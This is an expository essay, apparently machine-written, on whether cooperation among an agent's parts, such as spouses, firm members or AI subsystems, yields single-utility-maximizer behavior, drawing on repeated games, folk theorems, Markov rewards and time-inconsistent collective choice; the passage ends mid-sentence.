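# Whether cooperation among an agent's parts makes the whole behave like a single utility maximizer

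## Agents made of parts, and the repeated game they play

A composite agent is a decision maker whose behavior results from the choices of several parts with their own aims. One example is a married couple with a shared bank account. The two disagree about how much to earn, spend, save and rest, but the shops and the tax office see only what the couple ends up doing. A firm is another example, since its owners, managers and staff want different things. Some writers describe a single human mind this way, and some AI systems consist of several programs that engineers train toward different targets.

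For a long time economists assumed that a couple's purchases, savings and working hours would look like the choices of one person with fixed aims. They gave the household a single utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every outcome so that the agent always picks the available outcome with the highest number. Chiappori and Mazzocco (2017), in *Static and Intertemporal Household Decisions*, survey this "unitary" model and the evidence against it. The most popular test concerns income that neither spouse works for. If the couple behaves like one person, an extra 100 of this income should change its spending in the same way whether the wife or the husband receives it, because only the total enters the budget. Studies generally find that the change in spending depends on who receives the money.

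### Parts and Pareto weights

The obvious repair is to give each spouse a utility function. Each spouse is then a part, or subagent, of the couple, which is "the whole". To reach one decision, economists multiply each utility function by a number, called its Pareto weight, and add the results. Suppose a week at the sea is worth 6 to the wife and 2 to the husband, and a week in the mountains is worth 3 to her and 4 to him. If both weights are 1, the sea scores 8 and the mountains 7, so the couple goes to the sea. Doubling the husband's weight changes the scores to 10 and 11, so they go to the mountains.

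Chiappori and Mazzocco treat the weights as a measure of each spouse's power over decisions, and they point out that the unitary model is correct if the weights never change. The weighted sum is then an ordinary utility function, and the couple chooses as a single person with that function would. If the weights depend on who earns what, the unitary model no longer holds in general, and the test with the extra 100 can fail.

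A group can have a usable utility function that isn't a weighted sum, or anything like an average, of its members' utility functions. *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption* (Csaszar and Eklund, 2026) starts from a firm's voting rule and works out which utility function would produce the firm's choices. If two managers each independently approve a project half the time, the firm approves it a quarter of the time when both votes are needed and three quarters of the time when one is enough. When both votes are needed, the firm's utility function is close to the lower of the two managers' utilities at every point, which makes the firm more averse to risk.

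Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, propose a test close to the outsider's question. A group counts as one agent if treating it as a rational agent with a goal successfully predicts what it does. One of their examples is the actor-critic system, a common design for programs that learn from rewards. The critic's target is to predict accurately how much reward each action will bring, and the actor's target is a high prediction from the critic. Neither part has the reward itself as its target, but they prove that, in a one-step version, a model with a single reward-maximizing agent describes the pair correctly. They also warn that any behavior maximizes a utility function that gives every outcome the same number, so finding a utility function that fits a group's behavior is informative only if that function rules out some other behavior.

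In the same paper they simulate five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who vote on how much their countries will pollute. They change the citizens' preferences and try to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as a single agent with a simple utility function. When voters pay for the effect of their votes on others, the error is 95% lower than that of a baseline that predicts no change. It is 89% lower when the median vote decides, but 9% higher when a randomly drawn citizen decides. How well the single-agent model predicts a country's behavior therefore depends heavily on how its citizens reach a decision, even when the citizens are the same.

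The managers and voters in these models have no memory, though, so nobody votes differently today because of what somebody else did last year. Couples and business partners do remember, and much of what holds them together depends on it.

### The game, played once

A small game shows why. Every month, two parts can each do the other a favor that lowers the giver's payoff by 1 and raises the receiver's by 3. A part cooperates if it does the favor and defects if it doesn't. The first number in each cell is the first part's payoff.

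| | Second part cooperates | Second part defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First part cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **First part defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the two parts play it once, each choosing without seeing the other's choice. If the second part cooperates, the first gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If the second part defects, the first gets 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. Defecting is better by 1 either way, and the same is true for the second part. Both therefore defect and get 0, although each would have got 2 if both had cooperated. In the MIT lecture *Repeated Games*, Ozdaglar (2010) states that in a game of this shape defection strictly dominates cooperation, and mutual defection is the only equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither side gains by switching alone.

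Talking beforehand does not help, because each can promise to cooperate and still gain 1 by breaking that promise. A court that fined every defector more than 1 would help. Cooperation would then be the better choice whatever the other did, and the two could rely on a contract.

### When there is no court

Many composite agents have no such judge. The English Court of Appeal's *Balfour v. Balfour* (1919) shows this for couples. In 1916 Mr. Balfour went back to his government post in Ceylon while his wife stayed in England on her doctor's advice. He promised her £30 a month until she returned. After the marriage broke down, she sued for the money and won at trial, but the appeal judges reversed the decision. They accepted that a husband and wife could make a binding contract if they meant to, but held that the Balfours had never meant their arrangement to have legal consequences. Lord Justice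 Atkin said of spouses in general that "the parties themselves are advocates, judges, Courts, sheriff's officer and reporter," and thought that the small courts would have to multiply a hundredfold if such promises were enforceable.

A modern couple can put more in writing, but not everything. Theloudis, Velilla and colleagues (2023), in *Commitment and the Dynamics of Household Labor Supply*, note that spouses have few legal ways, if any, to bind themselves to a lifelong plan for sharing resources whatever happens to either of them. In most countries, for example, they cannot sign away the right to divorce. The parts of other composite agents are even less able to make binding agreements. Two departments of one company generally cannot sue each other, because the law treats the company as a single person. Someone who resolves in January to exercise in June cannot legally enforce that resolution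 against himself when June comes.

The remaining possibility is an agreement that each side keeps because it benefits from doing so. In Telser's (1980) *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, each party decides for itself whether to continue, with no third party involved. It stops if and only if its immediate gain from stopping exceeds the present value of what it expects to gain by continuing. The game therefore has to repeat, because the parties keep the agreement for the sake of future gains.

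### The game, repeated

The two parts play every month, with no fixed last month. The lack of a fixed end is essential, because if both parts knew that month 120 was the last, neither would have anything to lose by defecting then. Since they would defect in month 120 whatever happened in month 119, they would defect in month 119 too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier month.

A payoff next month usually counts for less than the same payoff today. The discount factor, written δ, is the number between 0 and 1 by which a part multiplies a payoff for each period it is delayed. With δ = 0.9, a payoff of 10 next month is worth 9 now, and the same payoff in two months is worth 8.1. A stream of payoffs u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on is then worth

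u₁ + δu₂ + δ²u₃ + …

The discount factor can represent the chance that the relationship continues, rather than impatience. A perfectly patient part that sees a 90% chance each month of the relationship lasting into the next should weigh the future exactly as an impatient part with a monthly discount factor of 0.9 would if it were certain the relationship would last.

Repetition also lets a plan depend on past moves. *Repeated Games*, a course chapter from MIT OpenCourseWare, defines a history as the list of everything the players have done so far, and a strategy as a rule that names a choice for every possible history. One such strategy is permanent defection, which game theorists usually call "grim trigger". A part that follows it cooperates in the first month and keeps cooperating until either part defects, then defects forever.

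Suppose both parts follow this rule. A part that keeps cooperating gets 2 every month, which is worth 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + …, or 2/(1 − δ). A part that defects gets 3 this month. From then on the other defects every month, and the best the first can do against that is defect as well, for 0. Its total is 3. Cooperation is at least as good when

2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3, which means δ ≥ 1/3.

Telser's condition also gives a threshold of one third. Stopping gains 1 now (3 instead of 2), while continuing is worth 2δ/(1 − δ) from next month on. At δ = 0.5, a cooperator expects a total of 4 against the defector's 3, so the agreement holds. At δ = 0.2, the cooperator's total is only 2.5, and the agreement collapses in the first month. With a threshold of one third, two perfectly patient parts would need only a one-in-three chance of meeting again. The threshold depends on the payoffs, and it rises to one half in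 Ozdaglar's version of the game, where mutual cooperation gives each player 1, a lone defector gets 2, and the other two payoffs are unchanged.

The threat must also be one that the parts would carry out. A husband who threatens to burn the house down if his wife overspends might scare her into saving, but if she overspent anyway, carrying out the threat would destroy his own home. Game theorists exclude such threats by requiring a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no part gains by deviating alone after any history, including histories the strategies would never produce. The threat of permanent defection meets this requirement when δ is at least 1/3. If nobody has defected yet, the calculation above shows that neither part gains by defecting. If somebody has, each part expects the other to defect in every future month, so cooperating would lower its payoff that month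 from 0 to −1. Both would be better off if they forgave and started again, but neither can bring that about alone.

Patience makes cooperation possible but not certain. Northwestern University's *Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that two parts that defect every month regardless of the past are also in equilibrium, however patient they are. A result called the folk theorem shows that sufficiently patient players can sustain a very wide range of other patterns too, so something besides patience has to explain why the parts settle on cooperation.

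### Behavior that depends on the past

This kind of cooperation works only because the parts remember the past. Their behavior is history-dependent, meaning they can act differently in the same external situation if what happened before was different.

Real couples also seem to behave this way, though the best evidence concerns a gentler mechanism than punishment. Theloudis and colleagues illustrate it with a model of two spouses who divide their income in proportion to their Pareto weights. Suppose both weights start at 1, so each spouse gets half. In the first year, the wife's prospects outside the marriage improve so much that she would leave if she still got only half, so the couple raises her weight to 1.5, which gives her 60%. In the second year those prospects vanish, but she keeps her 60% because the couple renegotiates only when one of them would otherwise leave. Another couple with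 the same incomes and the same second-year prospects, but an uneventful first year, still divides everything equally.

To look for this kind of memory, Theloudis and colleagues followed married couples in the United States for about two decades. When one spouse's wage rose unexpectedly, that spouse later worked less and the partner worked more. Couples also responded to wage changes from several periods earlier, and income and wealth effects could not explain the pattern. The researchers rejected both a model with weights fixed at marriage and one in which the spouses bargain afresh each period, although many individual couples seemed to have fixed weights. Chiappori, Theloudis and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *Commitment and the dynamics of household labor supply*, using data from 15 European countries from 2005 to 2019. They rejected the same two models in 11 countries but could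 not reject fixed weights in Bulgaria, Cyprus, Slovakia and the United Kingdom.

These studies are good evidence that the past affects a couple's joint decisions, but weaker evidence about the game above. The weights in them change because a spouse could leave, which doesn't require anyone to cheat or retaliate. Theloudis and colleagues also assume that couples can keep to their plans up to the point where one spouse would leave, whereas in the game that commitment has to come from threats. They caution that their test does not directly apply to open-ended games between self-interested players.

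Two couples can have the same parts, with the same aims and strategies, and still behave differently because of their histories. Suppose the spouses in both couples follow permanent defection, with the same wages, the same prices and a discount factor of 0.9. Nobody in the first couple has ever defected, so they cooperate this month. In the second couple, one spouse defected once, six years ago, so they do not. An outsider who had watched only the first couple could describe it as one person who adds the two utilities with equal weights, since mutual cooperation gives a total of 4, a lone defection 2 and mutual defection 0. (Unequal weights would also work, as long as neither spouse had more than three quarters of the total weight.) That description fails for the second couple, which gets a total of 0 every month when it could get 4.

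Cooperation that rests on threats like these may or may not give the whole one fixed utility function. That depends partly on whether the outsider may count a defection from six years ago as part of the couple's present situation, and partly on which of the many possible threats the parts rely on. This matters in practice because an agent whose choices shift with its past may be open to a money pump, a sequence of offers that leaves it with less than it could have kept for free.

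## What it takes for behavior to fit one utility function

Suppose a couple relies on the threat of permanent defection to sustain cooperation. They cooperate one March, but one spouse later defects, so they do not cooperate in a later March with the same wages and prices. If a utility function may depend only on the external situation and the couple's choice in it, no function fits this behavior, because cooperating would need higher utility than defecting in the first March and lower utility in the second. Some function of the whole history does fit, but one would exist whatever the couple had done.

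### A utility function that fits anything

A utility function can be constructed to fit any behavior. After every possible history, it gives a score of 1 to the action the agent would take and 0 to every other action. The agent then scores 1 in every period, and no other course of action could score more. This works for a couple that cooperates, a couple that feuds and a robot that only twitches. The construction rules out no behavior in advance, like the utility function that gives every outcome the same number, which Jørgensen and colleagues warn about.

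Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used this observation against a well-known argument about advanced AI. The argument is that an agent whose choices fit no utility function can end up worse off than it needed to be, that a very capable AI would avoid this, and that it will therefore maximize a utility function and pursue some goal. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reduces Shah's reply to two premises: any behavior maximizes some utility function, and not all behavior is goal-directed. Fitting a utility function therefore doesn't make an agent goal-directed. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defines goal-directed behavior as consistently doing whatever makes certain favored outcomes more likely.

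Shah's critics mostly don't dispute his logic. The *Comment* accepts it as technically sound but argues that Shah misses an important connection between coherence and goal-directedness, and Grace argues that coherence arguments still imply a pressure toward goals. Someone who pays to swap an apple for a banana, the banana for a cherry and the cherry for the original apple might love going in circles, but hardly anyone trains an AI or runs a business to reward circling. That is a good reason to expect agents to care about outcomes, but it comes from facts about training and competition, not from the mathematics of coherence. Shah is therefore right about what the theorems prove, even though his critics may well be right about which utility functions are likely.

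The same issue comes up in reinforcement learning, which trains programs with numerical rewards. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) starts from an agent whose preferences between histories obey the standard axioms of expected utility. A suitable reward then always exists, namely the amount by which each event raises the utility of the history so far. Computing this reward can require remembering the entire past. A reward that depends only on the latest experience requires one more axiom. Roughly, if the same event comes before two different histories, it must multiply the difference between their utilities by a factor from 0 to 1 that depends only on that event. The couple in the two Marches violates this axiom because a defection reverses its ranking of cooperation and feuding, which multiplying by a factor from 0 to 1 cannot do.

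The claim that cooperation turns a composite agent into a utility maximizer is empty unless it specifies what the utility function may depend on.

### Three tests that an agent can fail

The *same-choice test* requires an agent to choose the same thing whenever it faces the same options in the same external situation. It also includes the contraction condition, which the economist Amartya Sen made prominent. Under this condition, if the agent chooses an option from a set, it must still choose that option when other options are removed. For example, a couple that picks the sea over the mountains and the city must still pick the sea when the city's hotels are full.

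This condition guarantees a utility function if the agent picks exactly one option from every set it could face and there are finitely many options. Suppose its choices between pairs ran in a circle: the sea over the mountains, the mountains over the city, and the city over the sea. Whatever it picked from all three would lose to one of the others in a pair, which breaks the condition. Without circles, the options form a single ranking, and giving higher numbers to higher-ranked options produces a utility function. A family of three that decides by majority vote can easily fail the condition. If one member ranks the options sea, mountains, city, another ranks them mountains, city, sea, and the third ranks them city, sea, mountains, their votes on pairs produce this same circle.

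The *same-plan test* requires the agent to carry out its plan unless it learns something new. Economists call this time consistency or dynamic consistency. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives a precise version for two plans that begin with the same action. The agent must rank the two plans today the same way it ranks what remains of them after taking that action.

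The *sure-loss test* requires that no sequence of offers leave every part worse off, however chance turns out, than if the whole had refused them all. It also requires that the whole never pass up an available result that would make every part better off. The family of three fails if it votes on one offer at a time. Starting with a booking at the sea, it will pay 10 to change to the city, 10 more to change to the mountains and another 10 to return to the sea, which leaves it with the original booking and 30 less. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an essay on how advanced AI would reason, also opens with an example of circular preferences. Schwarz's *Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?* sets out the general argument that an agent that doesn't maximize expected utility violates at least one axiom, and that any violation disposes it to a series of choices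 certain to leave it worse off than it could have been.

An agent can pass some of these tests and fail others. *Why Subagents?* describes a committee that must agree unanimously before it changes its pizza. One member wants pepperoni, the other wants mushrooms, and the committee keeps whichever topping it has. No utility function over toppings describes its refusal to trade in either direction, yet nobody can drain its money. The feuding couple follows its original plan, which called for feuding after a defection, but each spouse misses a payoff of 2 every month.

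### Making the past part of the situation

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that certain tasks can't be captured by any Markov reward, which is a reward that depends only on the current situation and action. In one of their examples, a robot on a grid must always move in the same direction, but any direction will do. Another example has the same structure as the problem of a couple who want to alternate yearly trips between the sea and the mountains and don't mind which comes first. They would accept the sea in odd years and the mountains in even years, or the reverse. If a reward based only on the destination and whether the year is odd or even makes both plans best, the two destinations must be equally good in odd years and equally good in even years. Going to the sea every year is then just as good as alternating, so the reward doesn't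 capture the couple's wish to take turns.

Such tasks turn up even when tasks are chosen at random. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable behaviors, 200 at a time, in small environments, most with four situations and three actions. In nearly every batch, some sets had no Markov reward that made exactly those behaviors best. Such sets became more common as the acceptable behaviors differed more from one another.

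*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) shows that some Markov reward makes a set of behaviors best if and only if the set consists of all behaviors that follow a separate list of permitted actions for each situation. Taking turns fails this condition because this year's permitted destination depends on last year's. A single reward can also be insufficient when an agent puts one aim absolutely before another, as parents might if they would accept no added danger to a child for any sum of money. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, identify a condition under which such preferences need at least two rewards, ranked by priority.

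Missing memory can be added to the description of the situation. If the situation includes where the couple went last year, a reward of 1 for going to the other place captures taking turns exactly. This augmented state consists of the external situation and whatever the agent remembers that affects its next choice. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025) contains a general result of this kind. If a monitor records the relevant facts about the past, an agent that looks only at the monitor and the present situation can do as well as one that consults the entire history.

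Parts that enforce an agreement by threatening each other have a compact augmented state. The game theorists Dilip Abreu, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti developed the method in papers from 1986 and 1990, for players who may observe each other's moves only imperfectly. Their method replaces the history with a promised payoff for each part, which is the total it can expect from now on if everyone follows the agreement.

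In the running game with a discount factor of 0.9 and the threat of permanent defection, only two pairs of promises occur, 20 for each part or 0 for each. When the promise is 20, both cooperate, and each gets 2 this month plus a promise of 20 for next month, worth 2 + 0.9 × 20 = 20. If either defects, the promise drops to 0 for both, so the defector's total is 3. When the promise is 0, both defect and the promise stays at 0, and a part that cooperated alone would get −1. In each case, this month's payoff plus next month's discounted promise equals the part's current promise, and neither part gains by deviating. Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti proved that the parts can achieve any promises that support one another in this way. To find all of them, one starts with a set large enough to contain every possible promise, removes those that no current payoff and remaining promise can support, and repeats.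 The promises that are never removed are the equilibrium payoffs.

The difference between the couple that cooperates and the couple with a defection six years ago can now be written down as a promise of 20 for the first and 0 for the second. The details of those six years no longer matter. Both couples follow the same fixed rule, which maps the external situation and the promise to an action. That rule is optimal if following it earns a reward of 0 and doing anything else earns −1.

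Calling this a utility function has advantages. Someone who knows the promise can predict the couple's next move, and the prediction can be proved wrong, because two couples with the same strategies and promise must act alike. Standard planning methods also apply. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) point out that Markov rewards suit dynamic programming, which solves a long problem one step at a time. They also mention recent work that adds a running total to the state, so an agent can aim to keep that total within a given range.

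But this function lacks much of what people usually want from a utility function. It gives feuding the top score whenever the promise is 0, even though both spouses would rather cooperate, so it no longer measures what is good for anyone. It passes the same-choice test only because the promise counts as part of the situation, and the couple still fails the sure-loss test. It also works only for one particular set of threats. If the spouses agree to forgive defections after a month, the couple needs a new function even though their aims haven't changed.

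An outside observer faces a further difficulty because promises can't be seen. *Why Subagents?* gives the example of a traveler who prefers New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. Splitting "New York" into two hidden states, one for each route, removes the inconsistency. An observer can always split states this way. For a market, the hidden state is the distribution of wealth among the traders. But if the observer adds a hidden state for every surprise, the utility function can fit any behavior. The augmented state explains behavior only if the observer limits in advance what it may contain.

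### Reversals when nobody cheats

The feuding couple's behavior all results from a defection. But even if neither part ever defects, the whole can abandon its plans if one part is more patient than the other.

Suppose two parts with equal weights share every payoff but have discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5. Their average discount factor is 0.70 for a payoff next period and 0.53 for a payoff the period after, when the individual factors are 0.81 and 0.25. If the whole can have 10 now or 14 next period, it compares 10 with 14 × 0.70 = 9.8 and takes the 10. If both payoffs come a period later, it compares 10 × 0.70 = 7 with 14 × 0.53 = 7.42 and plans to wait for the 14. When the next period arrives, it again faces 10 now or 14 a period later, and it takes the 10. The whole reverses its plan even though neither part's preference changed, since the patient part always wanted to wait and the impatient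 part always wanted the 10.

The reversal happens because the impatient part hardly cares about distant dates and so has little influence over choices about them. The whole multiplies payoffs by 0.70 for the first period of delay and by about 0.76 for the second, and this factor climbs toward 0.9 for later periods. The reversal can also leave the whole worse off. If it holds a claim to 10 next period, it will pay 0.1 now to exchange it for 14 the period after, and then pay another 0.1 to change back, unless it foresees the second exchange.

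This is compatible with the earlier result that a couple with fixed Pareto weights chooses like a single person. That result holds if the couple decides once, at the beginning, for all future dates. The inconsistency arises when the couple instead adds up the utilities again each period and measures every delay from the new present.

Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, proved that if the parts differ at all in patience, every way of combining their preferences into a collective utility function, not just adding utilities, is time inconsistent unless it ignores unanimous preferences or follows only one part. Voting doesn't help either, because it leads to circles like the family's unless the options are severely restricted. Real couples are likely to differ in patience. Jackson and Yariv cite an estimate from Canadian data that the wife of a 65-year-old man has a remaining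 life expectancy about 50% longer than his, which gives her more reason to save.

Jackson and Yariv (2014) tested the idea in *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, using experiments in which one person chose a stream of payoffs for others with different discount factors. Three quarters of these "social planners" favored the present in the way the theory predicts, and less than 2% were time consistent. Roughly a third chose as if they were adding up the others' payoffs. Spouses who bargain with each other might behave differently from one person deciding for others.

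Jackson and Yariv's theorem depends on the assumption that the whole ranks future payoffs in the same way at every date, as Millner and Heal (2018) point out in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*. Without that assumption, the whole can keep its plans by multiplying each part's weight by that part's discount factor every period, which amounts to keeping its original utility function. In the example, the weights go from 1 and 1 to 0.9 and 0.5. The whole then compares 10 × 1.4 = 14 with 14 × (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 14.84, and waits as planned.

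With shifting weights, the impatient part loses almost all its influence. After ten periods its weight is about 0.3% of the patient part's. The whole also makes different choices from the same options, since it took 10 over 14 at the start but one period later prefers to wait for the 14. It therefore passes the same-plan test but fails the same-choice test, unless the date counts as part of the situation. With fixed weights, the results here are reversed. Millner and Heal argue that the parts' own preferences can't settle which is better, but they think insisting on the same ranking at every date is often a mistake for a group that stays together.

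Pitis reached a similar result for artificial agents that serve several objectives and illustrated it with a procrastinator who values both play and work. A day of play is worth 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5, and a day of work is worth 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9.

| Plan | Value of play | Value of work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 0.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
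| Play today, then work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. Tomorrow the same calculation recommends one more day of play, and the procrastinator ends up playing every day, which has the lowest total of all. (This isn't a sure loss in the sense above, because the play objective does better than it would under the plan.)

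Pitis proves that, in general, no fixed weights can combine parts with different discount factors into a whole that keeps its plans. If the whole and its parts all obey the axioms of expected utility, and the whole is indifferent whenever every part is, then the whole's utility is a weighted sum of the parts' utilities, by a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi. If the whole must also keep its plans, moving one step into the future must multiply the sum by the whole's discount factor and each term by the corresponding part's. For arbitrary preferences, this is possible only if all the discount factors are equal.

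The solution is again to multiply each weight by the part's discount factor at every step. After one day of play, the weights are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Working from now on is worth 0.9 × 3.00 = 2.70, and another day of play first is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.70 = 2.68, so the procrastinator starts working. The rewards now depend on the past, but the agent only has to remember one extra number for each objective. Promised utility also requires one number per part, but Pitis's numbers can be calculated from the discount factors without knowing anyone's threats. Perfect consistency lets the first day's preferences govern every later day, so Pitis doesn't recommend it for every purpose and proposes a compromise in which old preferences gradually lose influence.

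An outsider who sees a household drop its plans therefore can't conclude that its members are punishing each other. The outsider can check by seeing whether the household's choices depend on what its members did before. With fixed weights and unequal patience, the household takes 10 now over 14 next period regardless of their past behavior, but spouses who rely on threats start to act differently after one of them defects.

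## How threats sustain cooperation, and the behavior they permit

A threat that keeps two spouses cooperating can also keep them in a much less equal arrangement. Suppose that in the running game the wife does her husband a favor every month, and he returns it only every second month. He averages 2.5 a month and she averages 0.5. If she expects both of them to defect forever once she refuses, she does better to go along with this, provided her discount factor is at least about 0.77. (She is most tempted in the months when he returns the favor, because defecting then brings her 3 at once.)

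### The folk theorem

Game theorists call results of this kind folk theorems, because the idea circulated among them in the 1950s before anyone published it. Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, gave an early version for players who discount the future. If a game can produce average payoffs that give every player more than some equilibrium of the game played once, then some subgame-perfect equilibrium of the repeated game gives the players those averages, provided they are patient enough.

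The proof generalizes the threat of permanent defection. The players follow an agreed path until somebody deviates, and then they play the one-shot equilibrium forever. The deviator gains once, by an amount that the game's payoffs limit, and then loses something in every later period. If the discount factor is close enough to 1, these losses outweigh the gain. The players have reason to carry out the threat because nobody gains by deviating alone from an equilibrium.

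In the running game, mutual defection gives each part 0, so patient parts can sustain any average payoffs above 0 that the four outcomes can produce. One part can average almost 2.67 while the other gets barely more than 0. Patience here replaces outside enforcement, such as a court. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents in social dilemmas, proves that players who can sign contracts or act through a mediator can reach the same payoffs as patient players in a repeated game.

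### Punishments that hurt the punisher

Friedman's threat can't push anyone below the payoff of the one-shot equilibrium. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, used harsher threats. A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff to which the others can hold it when it responds as well as it can. In the running game this is 0, the same as under mutual defection, so harsher threats add nothing. In other games they add a lot, as in this example from their paper, with the actions renamed:

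| | Second part helps | Second part sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **First part helps** | 1, 1 | 0, −2 |
| **First part sabotages** | −2, 0 | −1, −1 |

Each part does better by helping, whatever the other does, so if they play once, both help and each gets 1. But each can hold the other to 0 by sabotaging. Fudenberg and Maskin proved that two sufficiently patient players in a repeated game can sustain any feasible average payoffs above their minimax payoffs. The minimax payoff here is 0, so the parts can sustain an average of 0.5 each, or even 0.01 each.

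Punishment is hard to make credible in this game because the punisher gets −2 a month while the offender gets 0. Suppose the parts plan to sabotage an offender until the offense is no longer worthwhile, to punish anyone who refuses to join in, to punish anyone who refuses to punish the refuser, and so on. Each threat in the series has to be more severe than the one before. Lengthening the punishment eventually stops helping, because a part that discounts the future hardly cares about the distant end of a long punishment.

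In Fudenberg and Maskin's solution for two players, any deviation starts a punishment phase in which both players sabotage for a fixed number of months before returning to the agreed path. If either deviates during the punishment, the phase starts over.

Suppose two parts draw lots in public every month. There is a 75% chance that both must help and a 25% chance that both must sabotage, so each averages 0.5. They punish any deviation with one month of mutual sabotage. When the lot calls for sabotage, a part that helps gets 0 rather than −1, a gain of 1. The next month it gets −1 rather than the expected 0.5, a loss of 1.5. Complying is therefore at least as good when the discount factor δ satisfies 1.5δ ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 2/3. The same condition applies in the punishment month, since helping then gains 1 and delays the return to the lottery by a month.

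So two parts with a discount factor of 0.9 could spend a quarter of their lives sabotaging each other on schedule, although both would rather help every month and neither ever breaks the agreement. The whole they form fails the sure-loss test. Nothing in the folk theorem excludes this, because a subgame-perfect equilibrium only has to withstand deviations by one part at a time. (Parts that can talk might agree to drop such an arrangement, a possibility that Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, analyzed.)

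### Three or more parts

Mutual punishment may be impossible in a larger group, because no single combination of actions need hold everyone to the minimax payoff at once. Fudenberg and Maskin instead reward the punishers. Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla run a business together, and Anna breaks their agreement. Play then goes through these steps:

1. Ben and Carla hold Anna to her minimax payoff for long enough to wipe out her gain.
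2. If Ben refuses to take part, the punishment of Anna stops and a punishment of Ben begins. The same goes for Carla, and if Anna resists her own punishment, it starts again.
3. When a punishment has run its course, the three settle on a new path. The offender gets a little less than under the original agreement, and each punisher gets slightly more than it would have got as the last offender.

Ben may lose money for a limited time while he punishes Anna, but afterward he receives a bonus forever for having punished her. If he is patient enough, the bonus is worth more to him than the money he loses.

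This works only if the group can reward Ben and Carla without rewarding Anna equally. Fudenberg and Maskin therefore assumed that the players' payoffs can vary independently of one another, and gave an example of what happens when they can't. Three players each pick one of two options, and all of them get 1 if the three picks match and 0 if they don't. Two players can hold the third to 0 by picking different options. Yet no subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the players an average below 1/4, however patient they are. Even if the players pick at random, at least two of them must pick the same option with probability 1/2 or more, and the third can get at least 1/4 in that period by picking it too. Let *a* be the lowest average that any equilibrium allows. Since a player who deviates this way gets at least 1/4 now and an average of at least *a* afterward, *a* ≥ (1 − δ)/4 + δ*a*, and therefore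 *a* ≥ 1/4. The players can't make the punishment harsher because they would all share in it.

Abreu, Dutta and Smith (1994), in *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games*, found that a weaker condition is also sufficient, namely that no two players have equivalent utility functions. Two functions are equivalent if changing the zero point and the scale turns one into the other, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. If Anna and Ben have equivalent utility functions, they rank punishments the same way, so the group can't threaten each of them with a punishment that they find worse than the other's. The condition is also necessary in many games. A composite agent with two parts that want exactly the same thing may therefore have fewer threats available, and fewer possible patterns of behavior, than one whose parts all disagree.

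### How much the whole has to remember

Abreu (1988), in *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting*, proved that if players don't randomize, any path they can sustain in a subgame-perfect equilibrium can also be sustained with a simple penal code. For *n* players, the code consists of *n* + 1 paths: the agreed one and one punishment for each player. Whenever a player deviates, play moves to the start of that player's punishment, whatever the offense and whatever happened before. If a player deviates from its own punishment, the punishment starts again.

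The most effective threat against a player is to switch to the equilibrium that is worst for that player. In the running game this is permanent defection, which gives a part 0, the payoff it can always guarantee itself. No other threat can therefore sustain an agreement that permanent defection can't.

The whole's augmented state can therefore be small, recording only which path the parts are on and how far along it they are. The construction by Abreu and colleagues doesn't even require counting months, because a public lottery after each month of punishment determines whether the punishment continues. Three parts then need only seven states: one for the agreement and two for each part, one for punishing it and one for the period after its punishment.

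The parts may use more threats than they need to sustain cooperation. A couple, for example, may have a different way of punishing each kind of offense, but an outsider can't tell as long as neither partner offends.

### Almost any sequence of actions

Folk theorems usually concern average payoffs over an infinite future, which nobody can observe. In *Folk Theorems for the Observable Implications of Repeated Games*, Rasmusen (1992) instead studied the actions an outsider can see. He proved that any finite sequence of actions occurs in some subgame-perfect equilibrium if the players are patient enough and the payoffs meet a condition like Fudenberg and Maskin's. The result also holds if, instead of that condition, the game has a steady equilibrium that every player prefers to some other steady equilibrium.

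In his proof, the players agree to carry out the sequence and then move to a good equilibrium. If anyone deviates, they all switch immediately to a bad equilibrium and stay there. A player can lose only a limited amount during the sequence, while the difference between the good and the bad future goes on forever, so a sufficiently patient player does whatever the sequence requires. In his example, two perfectly patient players in a prisoner's dilemma both defect, then exploit each other in an irregular order for four periods, and cooperate from then on.

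In a later textbook chapter, *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information* (2005), Rasmusen concludes that, in an infinitely repeated game, learning that some subgame-perfect equilibrium produces a given pattern of behavior tells us nothing. That is too strong if the outsider knows how patient the players are. For each sequence of behavior, the theorem guarantees only that some discount factor is high enough to sustain it, and longer sequences generally need more patience.

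The running game shows how much this matters. Suppose the agreement is that the second part does a favor every month for *T* months and gets nothing back, after which both cooperate forever. If the second part ever refuses, both defect forever. It loses 1 a month for *T* months and then gets 2 a month, while refusing gives it 0. Going along is at least as good when

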